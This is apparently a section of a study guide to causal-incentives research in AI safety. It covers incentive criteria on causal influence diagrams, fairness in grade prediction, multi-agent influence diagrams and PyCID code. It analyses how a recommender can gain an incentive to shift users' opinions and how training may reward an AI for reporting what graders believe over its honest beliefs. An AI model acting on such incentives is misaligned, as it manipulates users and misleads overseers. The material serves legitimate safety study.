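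The Causal Incentives Working Group has also written a gentler introduction, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a sequence of five blog posts. The first introduces the sequence, and the others cover causality, agency, incentives and reward hacking in turn. The post on incentives, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, is the best place to start because it explains all four types of incentive with a lawn sprinkler example and almost no notation.

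*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a conference tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), covers similar material and has slides and a video online. The slides define response incentives and instrumental control incentives but not the other two, then cover safe shutdown, recognising agents, games and generalisation. The tutorial is a good survey of the field, but a learner who wants to apply the criteria is better off going straight from the blog post to the paper.

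### Removing useless observations

In the blog post's example, Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn, knowing the weather forecast and whether his newspaper arrived. The graph has arrows from the weather to the forecast and the grass, from the sprinkler decision to the grass, and from the forecast and the newspaper to the sprinkler decision. The grass is his utility node.

Two of the four tests begin by deleting observations that cannot help. Write D for the decision, $Pa^D$ for everything the agent observes when it decides, and $U^D$ for the utility nodes downstream of D. An observation X is nonrequisite, meaning useless, if

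$$X \perp U^D \mid (Pa^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\},$$

where ⊥ stands for d-separation. In words, someone who already knows the decision and all the other observations learns nothing about utility from X.

Once the sprinkler decision and the forecast are known, the newspaper adds no information about the grass, because both paths between them are blocked. The first path goes through the sprinkler decision and is blocked there because the decision is known. The second runs from the newspaper to the sprinkler, back to the forecast, back to the weather and forward to the grass. The sprinkler is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path at that point, but knowing the forecast blocks it. The forecast is useful because the path from it back to the weather and on to the grass stays open.

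Deleting the arrows from all nonrequisite observations gives what the paper calls the minimal reduction. The agent can do just as well without these observations, because each action has the same expected utility whatever values they take. It can act as if it had seen one particular value for each, so at least one optimal policy ignores them all.

Observations that the graphical test marks as unnecessary can be deleted together, because the test doesn't mark an observation as unnecessary just because another one duplicates it. For example, if two thermometers always agree, either can be deleted without losing information, but deleting both loses the temperature. The test keeps both because it uses only the graph, which has an open path from each thermometer to the temperature and doesn't show that they always agree.

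The conditioning set must be exactly right. In 1999, Nielsen and Jensen, whose textbook is covered earlier in this report, published a criterion that left D out of the conditioning set and kept X in it. Everitt and colleagues point out that, taken literally, this criterion would discard useful observations too, because conditioning on a variable d-separates it from the rest of the graph.

### The four criteria

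| Incentive | What it means | Test on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better by observing X than by not observing it | Add the arrow X → D. X is then not nonrequisite. (X must not be downstream of D.) |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in X | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D |
| Value of control | The agent could do better if it also chose how X behaves | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node |
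| Instrumental control incentive | The decision affects utility by way of X | The graph has a directed path from D through X to a utility node |

Value of information is the quantity from the founding example. If X is nonrequisite, seeing it can't change which action is best. The converse was harder to prove, because an open path means only that utility may depend on X, while an agent gains from X only if knowing it sometimes changes the best action. Everitt and colleagues therefore had to construct, for every graph that passes the test, a model in which knowing X sometimes changes the best action. They describe their proof as the first correct one. For Mr Jones, the weather and the forecast both pass the test, and the newspaper doesn't.

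There is a response incentive on a variable X if every optimal policy responds to X. A policy responds to X if, with the policy held fixed, intervening on X changes the decision for some setting ε of the noise terms, so that $D_x(ε) \neq D(ε)$. Since some optimal policy uses only requisite observations, there can be a response incentive on X only if a change in X can reach one of those observations along a directed path. Mr Jones's decision, for example, responds to the weather through the forecast. A safety researcher usually wants a response incentive on a shutdown button.

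For value of control, the agent chooses both its policy π and a new function g for X, which may depend only on X's existing direct causes and noise term. X has value of control if

$$\max_{\pi} E_\pi[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g} E_\pi[U_g].$$

Influence runs only forward along arrows, so X needs a directed path to utility, and that path may pass through the decision. Mr Jones would like to control the weather, and also the forecast, by making it more accurate. In the original graph, the newspaper's only path to the grass uses the arrow that the minimal reduction deletes.

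He can't control the weather, however, so value of control includes many things an agent will never touch. The instrumental control incentive keeps only those within its reach. Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, the incentive exists. Formally, for every optimal policy π* and some alternative decision d,

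$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D],$$

where $pa^D$ is what the agent has observed and $X_d$ is the value X would have taken under d. This is the nested counterfactual from the recommender example. The test doesn't need the minimal reduction, because a path that starts at D can never use an arrow into D. For Mr Jones, only the grass passes.

Three of the four tests need a diagram whose arrows are causal. The fourth, value of information, also works on a statistical diagram. Suppose X copies D and U = X + D. An analyst could also write U = 2D and leave out the arrow from X to U. Both versions fit the data under every policy, but only the first shows the incentive to control X.

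### Predicting grades

In the paper's first example, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades and rewards it for accuracy. The model sees each applicant's high school and gender. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. Gender, by assumption, affects nothing except the model's input. The arrows are

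race → school → education → grade → accuracy,

together with school → prediction, gender → prediction and prediction → accuracy.

1. Test gender. Its direct route to accuracy passes through the prediction, which is known. Its other route turns at the prediction, a collider, and continues through the school, which is known and blocks it. Gender is nonrequisite, so delete its arrow.
2. Test the school. The path through education and grade to accuracy is open. The school is requisite, so keep its arrow.
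3. Look for directed paths to the prediction in what remains. Race has one through the school, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. Gender has none.

Everitt and colleagues connect this result to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if their race or gender had been different. They prove that every optimal policy violates this standard for an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute. Training for accuracy can therefore reward the model for treating applicants differently by race, even though it isn't given their race.

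Deleting the arrow from school to prediction removes the incentive, since race then has no path to the prediction. An invented example shows how much accuracy the model loses. Applicants are split evenly between two racial groups. School A takes 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and everyone else goes to school B. Students from A earn a high grade with probability 0.7, and students from B with probability 0.3. The model predicts a high or low grade, and its accuracy is the share of correct predictions.

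| | Model sees the school | Model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Best accuracy if it also sees race | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Response incentive on race | Yes | No |
| Value of information for race | No | Yes |

The last two rows disagree, which tends to surprise beginners. When the school is an input, the model's predictions depend on race, even though adding race as an input wouldn't improve them. Removing the school makes the predictions independent of race, but adding race would then make them more accurate. That should worry the university if another input, such as a postcode, later turns out to be correlated with race.

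The table also shows that the redesign removes the reward for unfairness but still allows a model to be unfair. Without the school, every prediction is right half the time, so a model that predicts high for women and low for men is as accurate as any other. To prevent this, the university should also remove the gender input.

Whether to remove the school is a separate, moral question. Some people would consider it legitimate to judge applicants by their schooling, and Carey and colleagues include path-specific definitions of fairness, which allow influence along some paths but not others.

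### The recommender's incentives

The second example is the fuller recommender graph from the first section. The algorithm's only observation, its model of the user's original opinions, is requisite, because the path from it to the clicks is open even when the posts are known. Nothing gets deleted, and the tests give these results:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
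|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model of opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Not defined | Not defined | Yes | Yes |

The designers wanted the incentive on clicks. The incentive on influenced opinions, which comes from the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks, is the worrying one. With the numbers from the first section, where showing political posts is the best policy, the two sides of the definition are 0.2 and 0.4, so the incentive exists in that model.

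"Incentive" is a slightly misleading word, though, because the definition requires only that the two sides differ. With different numbers, a fresh user might click on political posts with probability 0.6, but reading them makes users weary and lowers this to 0.5, while apolitical posts get clicks with probability 0.2. Political posts are still best. If the algorithm showed political posts but opinions stayed as apolitical posts would have left them, the click probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. By the definition, the algorithm has an instrumental control incentive on opinions, even though its influence on them reduces clicks.

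*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a doctoral thesis that extends the paper, adds a definition of intent that separates these cases. In one version, an algorithm intends to influence X if its best policy would do as badly as an alternative policy after losing only its influence over X. In the first model, political posts without the influence on opinions get 0.2, the same as apolitical posts, so the algorithm intends the influence. In the second model they get 0.6, so it doesn't. Intent and the instrumental control incentive have the same graphical test, so an analyst needs the numbers to tell them apart.

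Carey also revises the proposed redesign, which rewards the algorithm for the clicks that a separate user model predicts. In the revised version, the reward is the clicks that the user would have given after seeing inert posts that don't change their opinions. Nobody can observe those clicks, because the user saw the real posts, so the designers have to infer them under further assumptions.

Even a perfect version of the algorithm might change opinions by accident. The thesis calls this an impact incentive, meaning that every optimal policy moves a variable X away from where some baseline policy would leave it. A graph admits an impact incentive on X whenever X and a utility node are both downstream of the decision, as influenced opinions and hypothetical clicks are here. Designers can try to prevent the accidental change by penalising any drift from the baseline, but the penalty gives the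 algorithm a new incentive to control opinions so that they stay close to the baseline.

### What the tests leave open

Like d-separation, the criteria can only rule out incentives. A positive result means only that some choice of numbers produces the incentive. Carey proves this for the instrumental control incentive with a simple model in which the decision is 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1, but it would get 0 if X took the value it has when the decision is 0. Such a model exists for any graph with the right path, so a positive result doesn't establish that a particular recommender has the incentive.

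Carey notes that variables which aren't d-separated are dependent in almost all models that fit the graph, but an incentive the graph allows can be absent from many of them. In the founding example, the survey has no value across a wide range of payoffs, since it is useless whenever the loss in a poor market is below about 2.8.

A real incentive also doesn't guarantee that a system will act on it. The definitions apply to optimal policies, and a trained system may never discover that political posts change minds. It may also have learned a different goal that happened to agree with the reward during training.

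Whether an agent has an instrumental control incentive can depend on what the analyst calls the agent. Carey credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning. If the whole algorithm is the agent and reward is its utility, its action affects the next state, which affects the reward, so it has an instrumental control incentive on that state. The incentive disappears if the agent is just the part that picks the action with the highest estimated value, because that estimate depends only on the current state and the action. The physical system and its effects are the same under both definitions.

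Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with actor-critic methods, in which one component chooses actions and another scores them. The actor's only objective is a good score, so it has no incentive to control the state under the single-decision test. It still behaves as if it had one, because the critic learns to predict reward. They therefore recommend the single-decision test only when nothing else in the system adapts to the change being considered. This condition is demanding, so beginners should check it before trusting a negative result.

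Systems that make several decisions need similar care. Carey's example is a two-dial lock that opens on 9, 9. Someone has a reason to control the second dial only if they have set the first to 9. An analyst can still rule an incentive out by treating every decision but one as a chance node and applying the usual test.

### Carey's own assessment

Carey ends the thesis by asking where causal models of incentives have succeeded. The clearest success is in organising the field. Researchers had worried separately about systems that manipulate users, tamper with their training data or make self-fulfilling predictions. In each case, the system has an instrumental control incentive on something delicate, and many proposed remedies amount to making it ignore one causal path. Carey calls the use of these ideas in designing real systems only a partial success. There are few examples, and one of the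 main ones is a toy recommender.

The thesis gives several reasons. To make a recommender ignore its effect on opinions, designers need either the system's own causal model of that effect or data on how opinions change without the recommender's influence. Carey wrote in 2024 that most leading AI systems didn't use causal models, and that any causal knowledge they had was spread over their weights and hard to extract. A redesigned system may also perform worse.

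The graphical tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is, although the safety of a shutdown button can depend on exactly how a system responds to it. Measuring that strength requires comparing what happened with what would have happened in the same case, which no experiment can do without extra assumptions. Carey recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing concepts and then looking for uses.

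Everitt, Carey and colleagues had already answered some of this in *Agent Incentives*. They accept that the tests can't compare the strengths of incentives, that the analyst must know the causal structure, and that the diagrams cope badly with relationships that change over time. They reply that an analyst can reach firm conclusions without knowing any numbers, and that the structure often follows from how designers build the system and its objective.

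This reply is convincing for the parts of a system that somebody coded, but weaker for arrows that run through people, which matter most in the recommender. Still, to know whether an incentive is possible, an analyst needs to decide only whether posts affect opinions at all, which is much easier than estimating by how much. The difficulty of measuring counterfactuals also doesn't arise, as Carey acknowledges, until somebody asks how strong the incentive is.

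### Reading a 2026 paper

Readers can test whether this material is enough by trying a recent paper that uses it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams (CIDs) to study whether developers can train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things the developers can't check. Its running example is a system that reads three weather measurements and answers questions. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the system nor the developers observe it directly, so the reward can depend only on the question, the measurements and the answer.

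Their introduction to CIDs is a single paragraph, with definitions in an appendix. A reader needs to know node types, information arrows, policies, expected utility and conditional probability. They also need soft interventions, which replace a variable's behaviour instead of fixing its value. These represent changes between training and deployment, and a reader of *Agent Incentives* has already met one as the function g in value of control. Counterfactuals aren't necessary, because here a CID is a Bayesian network with decisions and utilities added. (The response and instrumental control incentives need the richer version with functions and noise terms.)

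Friedl and colleagues don't apply the four criteria, but doing so is a good exercise for a learner and quickly shows why the problem is hard. Given the question, the measurements and the answer, sunshine is d-separated from reward. It therefore has no value of information, so during training the system gains nothing from working out whether the sun shone. The graph does admit a response incentive on sunshine, because sunshine affects measurements that the system has to report.

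Their main result applies when the people or programs that grade the answers make no mistakes during training but would in other circumstances. During training, a system that gives its honest best guess then earns the same reward as one that predicts what the grader will believe. Training that chooses between capable systems only by their reward may therefore produce either.

The group's material is enough to follow the definitions and the argument behind this result, but not all the proofs. Some of the theorems rely on Richens and Everitt's 2024 result that robust agents learn causal models, so they share its assumptions. One is that the decision affects utility only directly, not through other variables, which rules out the recommender. Someone who has read only the blog posts would probably understand the paper's main idea but struggle with its notation.

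### Publications since 2024

The list on the group's website ends with papers from 2024, but its members have kept publishing. Friedl and colleagues cite *Measuring goal-directedness*, from December 2024, and three papers from 2025: *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, *General agents contain world models* and *Higher-order belief in incomplete information MAIDs*. A member of the group also co-wrote the 2026 work on collective agency mentioned at the start.

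Most of these papers are about what an agent's behaviour reveals about its goals and its model of the world, or about agents whose models differ. Friedl and colleagues still cite *Agent Incentives* for their definition of a CID, so a learner who starts with that 2021 paper isn't learning an outdated framework.

### Fluency tasks covered

The ratings are judgements, as before.

| Resource | 3. Turn a training setup into a CID | 4. Apply the four criteria by hand |
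|---|---|---|
| Post on incentives (Everitt and colleagues) | One everyday example | Explains all four, without exercises |
| Conference tutorial (Carey and colleagues) | Several examples, briefly | Two of the four |
| *Agent Incentives* (Everitt and colleagues) | Two examples with reasons | Yes, with worked examples |
| Thesis (Carey) | The same two, and cases where the choice of graph changes the answer | Yes, with value of information and value of control in an appendix |

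None of these has exercises with solutions, so learners have to make their own. They can cover the answers to the two examples in *Agent Incentives*, work them out from the graphs, and check the results in PyCID. The group's material doesn't offer enough practice for the third task, because most of its examples come with the graph already drawn. The best substitute is probably to draw a CID for a system the learner has trained and ask a colleague to challenge each arrow.

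## Papers that combine causal graphs with games

The four incentive criteria apply to one system making one decision, and treat everyone else as part of its environment. Game theory textbooks cover how others respond, but they use payoff tables and game trees and barely mention causal graphs. A learner therefore has to turn to research papers to learn how to combine the two subjects.

Three papers cover most of what is needed. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) develops multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) as an efficient way to write down and solve games. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) defines subgames for MAIDs and uses them to define subgame perfect equilibrium. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond and colleagues) then gives the arrows a causal meaning,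 so that a researcher can ask how an intervention would change a game. A MAID with causal arrows is called a causal game.

### When one decision relies on another

In the first section's game, an algorithm chooses posts, and a user sees them before staying or leaving. The algorithm's best choice depends on the user's policy, but the user's best reply to each kind of post is the same whatever policy the algorithm follows, so backward induction starts with the user.

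Koller and Milch call this kind of dependence strategic relevance. A decision D relies on another decision D′ if changing only the policy at D′ can make an optimal policy at D stop being optimal. (The full definition has an extra condition for situations that never arise.) Their graph test for it is called s-reachability:

1. Add a node Π for the policy at D′, with a single arrow to D′.
2. Treat D, and everything the agent observes when making it, as known.
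3. Check whether Π is d-separated from that agent's utility nodes downstream of D. If it isn't, D relies on D′.

In symbols, D relies on D′ if

$$\Pi_{D'} \not\perp U^D \mid Pa^D \cup \{D\}.$$

This resembles the test for a useless observation, with an unknown policy in place of the observation. As with the incentive criteria, a positive result means only that the policy at D′ matters for some choice of numbers.

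The user doesn't rely on the algorithm, because every path from the algorithm's policy runs through the posts, which the user has seen. The algorithm does rely on the user, because the path from the user's policy through the user's choice to the algorithm's payoff is open. In the inspection game, where neither player sees the other's choice, each relies on the other.

A relevance graph records these results. It has a node for each decision and an arrow from D′ to D whenever D relies on D′. If the arrows form no cycle, a researcher can solve the decisions one at a time in the order of the arrows, turning each solved decision into a chance node that follows its policy. If some decisions form a cycle, the researcher has to solve them together.

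Splitting a game this way can greatly reduce the number of policy combinations to check. If six decisions have four deterministic policies each, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, but only 4³ + 4³ = 128 if the relevance graph splits the decisions into two groups of three.

### The job market game

Hammond and colleagues use an example in which a worker is either hard-working or lazy. The worker knows which and chooses whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes only that choice before deciding whether to hire the worker.

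A job is worth 5 to the worker. Studying lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy one's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. Both types are equally likely.

The MAID has a circle for temperament, squares for the study and hiring decisions, and a diamond for each payoff. Its arrows are

- temperament → study → hiring;
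- temperament, study and hiring → worker's payoff;
- temperament and hiring → firm's payoff.

No arrow runs from temperament to hiring because the system can't observe temperament, and none runs from study to the firm's payoff because the firm doesn't value the degree itself.

The worker relies on the firm, because the path from the hiring policy through the hiring decision to the worker's payoff is open. The firm also relies on the worker, through a path that is easier to miss:

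worker's policy → study ← temperament → firm's payoff.

Study is a collider on this path, and the path is open because the hiring system observes study. A degree is evidence of temperament only if the two types study at different rates, and those rates depend on the worker's policy. The relevance graph therefore has a cycle, and the two decisions must be solved together.

Let m be the probability that the worker is hard-working, given what the hiring system has seen. Hiring gives the firm 3m − 2(1 − m) = 5m − 2, and rejecting gives −m, so the firm hires if m is above 1/3.

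The most obvious candidate for an equilibrium is that hard-working people study, lazy people don't, and the firm hires only graduates. But a lazy worker would then get 5 − 2 = 3 by studying and nothing otherwise, so this isn't an equilibrium. These are:

| Who studies | Firm's treatment of graduates | Firm's treatment of non-graduates | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Hires with any probability | Hires | 5 |
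| Half of hard-working workers | Hires | Hires with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| Everyone | Hires | Hires with probability at most 3/5 | 3.5 |

The second row is the hardest to check. A quarter of all workers are hard-working and don't study, and half are lazy and don't study, so a non-graduate is hard-working with probability 1/3. This makes the firm indifferent, so it is willing to randomise. Hard-working workers get 5 − 1 = 4 by studying and 5 × 4/5 = 4 by not studying, so they are also indifferent. Lazy workers would get only 3 by studying, so they don't study.

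The firm averages 0.5 in all three cases, so university doesn't help it here. The worker does best when nobody goes.

### A version that splits

Hammond and colleagues also consider a vacancy for which the firm cares only whether the worker has a degree. An arrow from study to the firm's payoff replaces the one from temperament. This removes the path that made the firm rely on the worker, and the new path does not create the same reliance because the hiring system observes study. The relevance graph has no cycle, so the hiring decision can be solved first.

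As an invented example, suppose the firm gains 3 by hiring a graduate, loses 1 by rejecting a graduate, and loses 2 by hiring a non-graduate. It then hires only graduates. Given that policy, both types study and get payoffs of 4 and 3.

The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which nobody studies and the firm hires no one. A worker who studied would still have no job and would be worse off for having studied. But this equilibrium depends on the firm's threat to reject graduates, which isn't credible because the firm would gain by hiring one.

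Subgame perfection doesn't rule this equilibrium out in the ordinary game tree, because the hiring system can't tell the worker's two types apart and so no smaller part of the tree counts as a subgame. The MAID does have a subgame for the hiring decision alone, and the threat is not credible there.

This advantage over the tree is limited, because game theorists have other ways to remove such threats. One is trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which requires policies to remain optimal when players occasionally make mistakes. If workers sometimes study by accident, the firm has to treat graduates sensibly. Hammond and colleagues prove that this refinement gives the same equilibria in a MAID as in the equivalent tree.

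They illustrate the difference between the two refinements with warehouse robots. Robot one moves fast or slowly, and robot two sees this and decides whether to patrol. Each cell gives robot one's expected payoff, then robot two's:

| | Robot two patrols | Robot two does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Robot one moves fast | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In a subgame perfect equilibrium, robot two patrols only if robot one moves fast. Robot one then gets 2 at either speed, so moving slowly is also optimal. But if robot two makes a mistake with a small probability ε after either move, robot one gets 2 + 2ε by moving fast and 2 − ε by moving slowly, so only moving fast passes the stricter test.

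### Interventions that players know about

If an analyst learns that a particular worker in the original job market game studied, the analyst can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody studies. The worker's expected payoff is 4 if only some hard-working workers study and 3.5 if everyone does. The answer to a question about a game is generally a set of values, because the evidence may fit several equilibria.

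Now suppose the government allocates university places by lottery, so that half of each type studies. The worker's expected payoff then depends on whether the firm knows about the lottery before it chooses its hiring policy.

If the firm knows, it realises that a degree is no longer evidence of temperament. Every applicant is hard-working with probability 1/2, which is above 1/3, so the firm hires them all. The worker gets 5 minus half the average payoff lost by studying, or 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

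If the firm doesn't know, it keeps the policy it had before, and the answer depends on which equilibrium that came from:

| Who studied before the lottery | Firm doesn't know | Firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Half of hard-working workers | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Everyone | 1.75 to 3.25 | 4.25 |

The first row has a wide range because the firm has never seen a graduate, so the equilibrium doesn't determine how the firm would treat one.

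Hammond and colleagues calculate a similar case, in which someone secretly makes the worker study. They give −1.5 and 3.5 as the possible payoffs, but a learner can also correctly get a value in between. If nobody studied before and the firm hires graduates with probability q, the payoff is 5q − 1.5.

The paper represents both kinds of intervention in one diagram, called a mechanised graph, which adds a node for each policy and a node for the probabilities or payoffs that determine every other variable. A secret intervention acts on the worker's decision, while a known intervention acts on the worker's policy node. An arrow runs from that node to the firm's policy node, so the firm can adapt to a known intervention.

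For a trained AI system, the distinction often depends on whether its developers retrain it after the change. The earlier recommender is an example with one agent. It lost its preference for political posts only when its designers retrained it with opinions held fixed.

The relevance graph can also show when the distinction doesn't matter. In the version where the firm cares only about degrees, its policy doesn't rely on the worker's. With the invented payoffs, starting from the subgame perfect equilibrium, the firm hires only graduates whether or not it knows about the lottery, so the worker's expected payoff is 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75 in both cases.

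This result depends on the choice of equilibrium. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires a policy to be good only in situations that arise, so the worker's policy can affect which hiring policies are optimal even in this version. The 2023 paper gives a second graph test for that case, and by that test the two decisions do rely on each other.

### Is the graph worth the new notation?

A MAID never needs to be larger than the equivalent game tree, and it can be exponentially smaller. The job market tree has eight endpoints, and the hiring decision appears at four places in it. If temperament consisted of five yes-or-no traits instead of one, the tree would have 128 endpoints but the MAID only nine nodes. (The tables of payoffs behind those nodes could still be large.)

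The MAID also makes it easier to see what depends on what. Hammond and colleagues point out that a reader of the tree has to compare payoffs at its endpoints to discover that the firm doesn't value the degree itself. In the MAID, the reader can see this from the missing arrow.

Game trees are better than MAIDs for lopsided games, such as one that ends immediately after one move but continues for several rounds after a different move. They also suit games in which the direction of influence changes, so that A sometimes depends on B and B sometimes depends on A. Game theorists have also developed more kinds of equilibrium for trees than for MAIDs.

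For a game with two or three moves, a tree or payoff table is usually quicker, because it shows the payoffs directly and the learner already knows the method. A MAID becomes worthwhile when there are several hidden variables or several decisions, or when the question is about an intervention. Someone who can already draw a CID can draw a MAID with little extra effort, and s-reachability uses only d-separation. Most of the new notation comes with mechanised graphs, and the list of symbols in the 2023 paper fills a whole page.

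The papers don't yet extend the four incentive criteria to multi-agent settings. Hammond and colleagues call this a natural next step, but "by no means trivial". One obstacle is that information can hurt an agent when others know the agent has it. Hammond and colleagues also assume that all players know the game's structure and probabilities, which may be unrealistic for AI systems built by competing developers.

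### A single-agent model from 2026

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) adapts this framework to the economics of computing systems. It extends the single-agent version of a causal game with limits on what the agent may choose and with inputs whose probabilities the modeller leaves open. These inputs let a modeller build a large model by connecting smaller ones.

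Their first example is a consumer who divides money between two periods. Savings are the only link between the periods, so the modeller can use backward induction.

For instance, suppose the consumer starts with 10, earns no interest or further income, and values spending c at √c, with the second period counting half as much as the first. In the second period the consumer spends all the savings a, which contributes 0.5√a. In the first period the consumer therefore chooses a to maximise √(10 − a) + 0.5√a, which means spending 8 and saving 2. A relevance graph splits a game in much the same way, though in this example one agent makes both decisions.

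Benthall and Lujan extend the model to repeated decisions. Their version can include how an agent forms its memory, instead of assuming that it updates its beliefs rationally. They are also developing software called scikit-agent. Their paper shows that researchers outside the original group, at the International Computer Science Institute, New York University and Johns Hopkins University, are building on the group's definitions. But they leave models with several agents to future work, so the paper isn't evidence that causal games have proved useful for analysing real multi-agent systems. A learner who knows CIDs and dynamic programming can start reading it without knowing any game theory.

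### What to read first

The best place to start is section 2 of the 2021 paper, which shows the job market game as both a tree and a MAID within a few pages. A learner can then read the 2023 paper for equilibria and interventions. Koller and Milch's paper is more useful after that, for someone who wants to understand or implement the solution algorithm.

| Paper | Needed from causality | Needed from game theory | Read first | Postpone |
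|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues, 2021 | d-separation | Nash equilibrium and game trees | Section 2 | Proofs and conversions between trees and MAIDs |
| Hammond and colleagues, 2023 | d-separation and interventions, then SCMs for counterfactuals | Randomised policies, private information and subgame perfection | The MAID part of 2.2, then 3.1, 4.1, 4.2, 5.2 and 5.3 | 4.3, 5.1, 6 and the appendices |
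| Koller and Milch, 2003 | Bayesian networks and d-separation, but not interventions | Nash equilibrium and game trees | Strategic relevance and relevance graphs | Proofs and running times |

The selected parts of the 2023 paper take up about 15 of its 44 pages of main text. The arrows in the 2021 paper's relevance graphs point the opposite way from those in the 2023 and 2003 papers, and a reader who misses this will solve games in the wrong order.

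Section 4.3, on counterfactuals in games, can wait because they are considerably harder than ordinary counterfactuals and none of the six fluency tasks requires them. The analyst has to decide how a player's random choices would have carried over to a different situation and which equilibrium the players would have reached there.

Section 5.1 and part of the appendices deal with agents that forget. For example, a player might have to make two matching choices against an opponent, but not remember the first when making the second. If the player randomises each choice separately, the choices will sometimes clash, and the game may have no equilibrium. Tossing one coin for both choices solves the problem. Forgetting matters for systems with limited memory, but a beginner can avoid it by starting with games in which each player makes one decision. A beginner can also leave the results about how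 quickly a computer can find equilibria until a game is too large to solve by hand.

### Fluency tasks covered

The ratings are judgements, as before.

| Paper | 2. Compute interventions and counterfactuals | 5. Solve a small game | 5. Draw it as a MAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koller and Milch, 2003 | No | Nash equilibria, with an algorithm | Yes |
| Hammond and colleagues, 2021 | No | Defines subgame perfect equilibrium for MAIDs | Yes, beside the equivalent tree |
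| Hammond and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, in games | Gives equilibria, but leaves much of the working to the reader | Yes, with several examples |
| Benthall and Lujan | No worked practice | Single-agent problems only | No |

The papers also give good practice in the first task, because learners must use d-separation repeatedly to find which decisions rely on each other. For the fifth task, the papers cover what the game theory textbooks leave out, but they don't replace the textbooks' exercises. A learner can practise by drawing the inspection game and the job market game from memory, testing whether either decision in each pair relies on the other, and deriving the equilibria before checking them in PyCID.

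## PyCID and other software

The sixth fluency task is to check results in code. PyCID is useful for this because it covers causal influence diagrams (CIDs), the four incentive criteria and games in one library. Its main drawback is its age. The latest release, 0.8.2, dates from September 2023 and probably requires an older version of Python. A learner who can't get it to run can still write most of the calculations with other libraries, because they are short.

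### How PyCID works

Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021) say they wrote PyCID because Python lacked good tools for influence diagrams. The two they found, pyAgrum and PySMILE, were Python wrappers around C++ code. They considered both hard to install, and neither handled causal diagrams or multiple agents.

PyCID extends pgmpy, a Python library for Bayesian networks. In pgmpy, each node has a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. PyCID adds interventions, decision and utility nodes, and methods that find the policy with the highest expected utility. A `CID` object represents a problem with one agent, and a `MACID` object represents a game. Separate functions apply the four incentive criteria, which need only the graph. Since version 0.8, PyCID has also used the game-solving program Gambit to find equilibria in which players randomise,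 according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid*.

Users can write a function for each node, and PyCID converts the function into a table. The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page gives a three-node example. The state S is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the agent sees S and chooses D to be −1 or 1, and utility is S × D. Under the best policy, D always equals S and utility is 1. Without the arrow from S to D, the agent can't see S and the average utility is 0 under every policy, so seeing S raises the best average utility by 1.

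Because PyCID relies on tables, every variable needs a finite set of values. A node that has five parents with ten values each has a table with 100,000 columns. The exam-score model from the *Primer* has continuous variables, so a learner would have to group their values into bins or use another tool.

### Four notebooks as a short course

The Causal Incentives project provides four tutorial notebooks that run in a browser through Google Colab. They roughly follow the order of this reference. The last two columns are suggestions and do not come from the notebooks.

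| Notebook | What it covers | Study first | Then reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBN tutorial | Causal networks and simple queries | Interventions, in the *Primer* | The recommender's click probabilities, 1 and 0.6 |
| CID tutorial | Decisions, utilities and optimal policies | The founding example | Its three values, 2, 3.25 and 5.5 |
| MACID tutorial | Several agents, subgames and Nash equilibria | Nash and subgame perfect equilibrium | The inspection game |
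| Incentive analysis tutorial | Methods for analysing an agent's incentives | *Agent Incentives* | Grade prediction |

Running a finished notebook takes almost no effort, so a learner should write down a prediction for each result before running the cell that computes it. The examples in the last column are better practice because the learner has to build the model from a description.

### Grade prediction in code

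This code builds the grade prediction graph and applies all four criteria. It uses the current syntax.

```python
import pycid

cid = pycid.CID(
    [("Race", "School"), ("School", "Education"),
     ("Education", "Grade"), ("Grade", "Accuracy"),
     ("School", "Prediction"), ("Gender", "Prediction"),
     ("Prediction", "Accuracy")],
    decisions=["Prediction"],
    utilities=["Accuracy"],
)

print(pycid.admits_voi_list(cid, "Prediction"))
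print(pycid.admits_ri_list(cid, "Prediction"))
print(pycid.admits_voc_list(cid))
print(pycid.admits_ici_list(cid, "Prediction"))
```

The output should be four lists with these members, though perhaps in another order:

| Criterion | Expected members |
|---|---|
| Value of information | School, Education, Grade |
| Response incentive | Race, School |
| Value of control | Race, School, Education, Grade, Accuracy |
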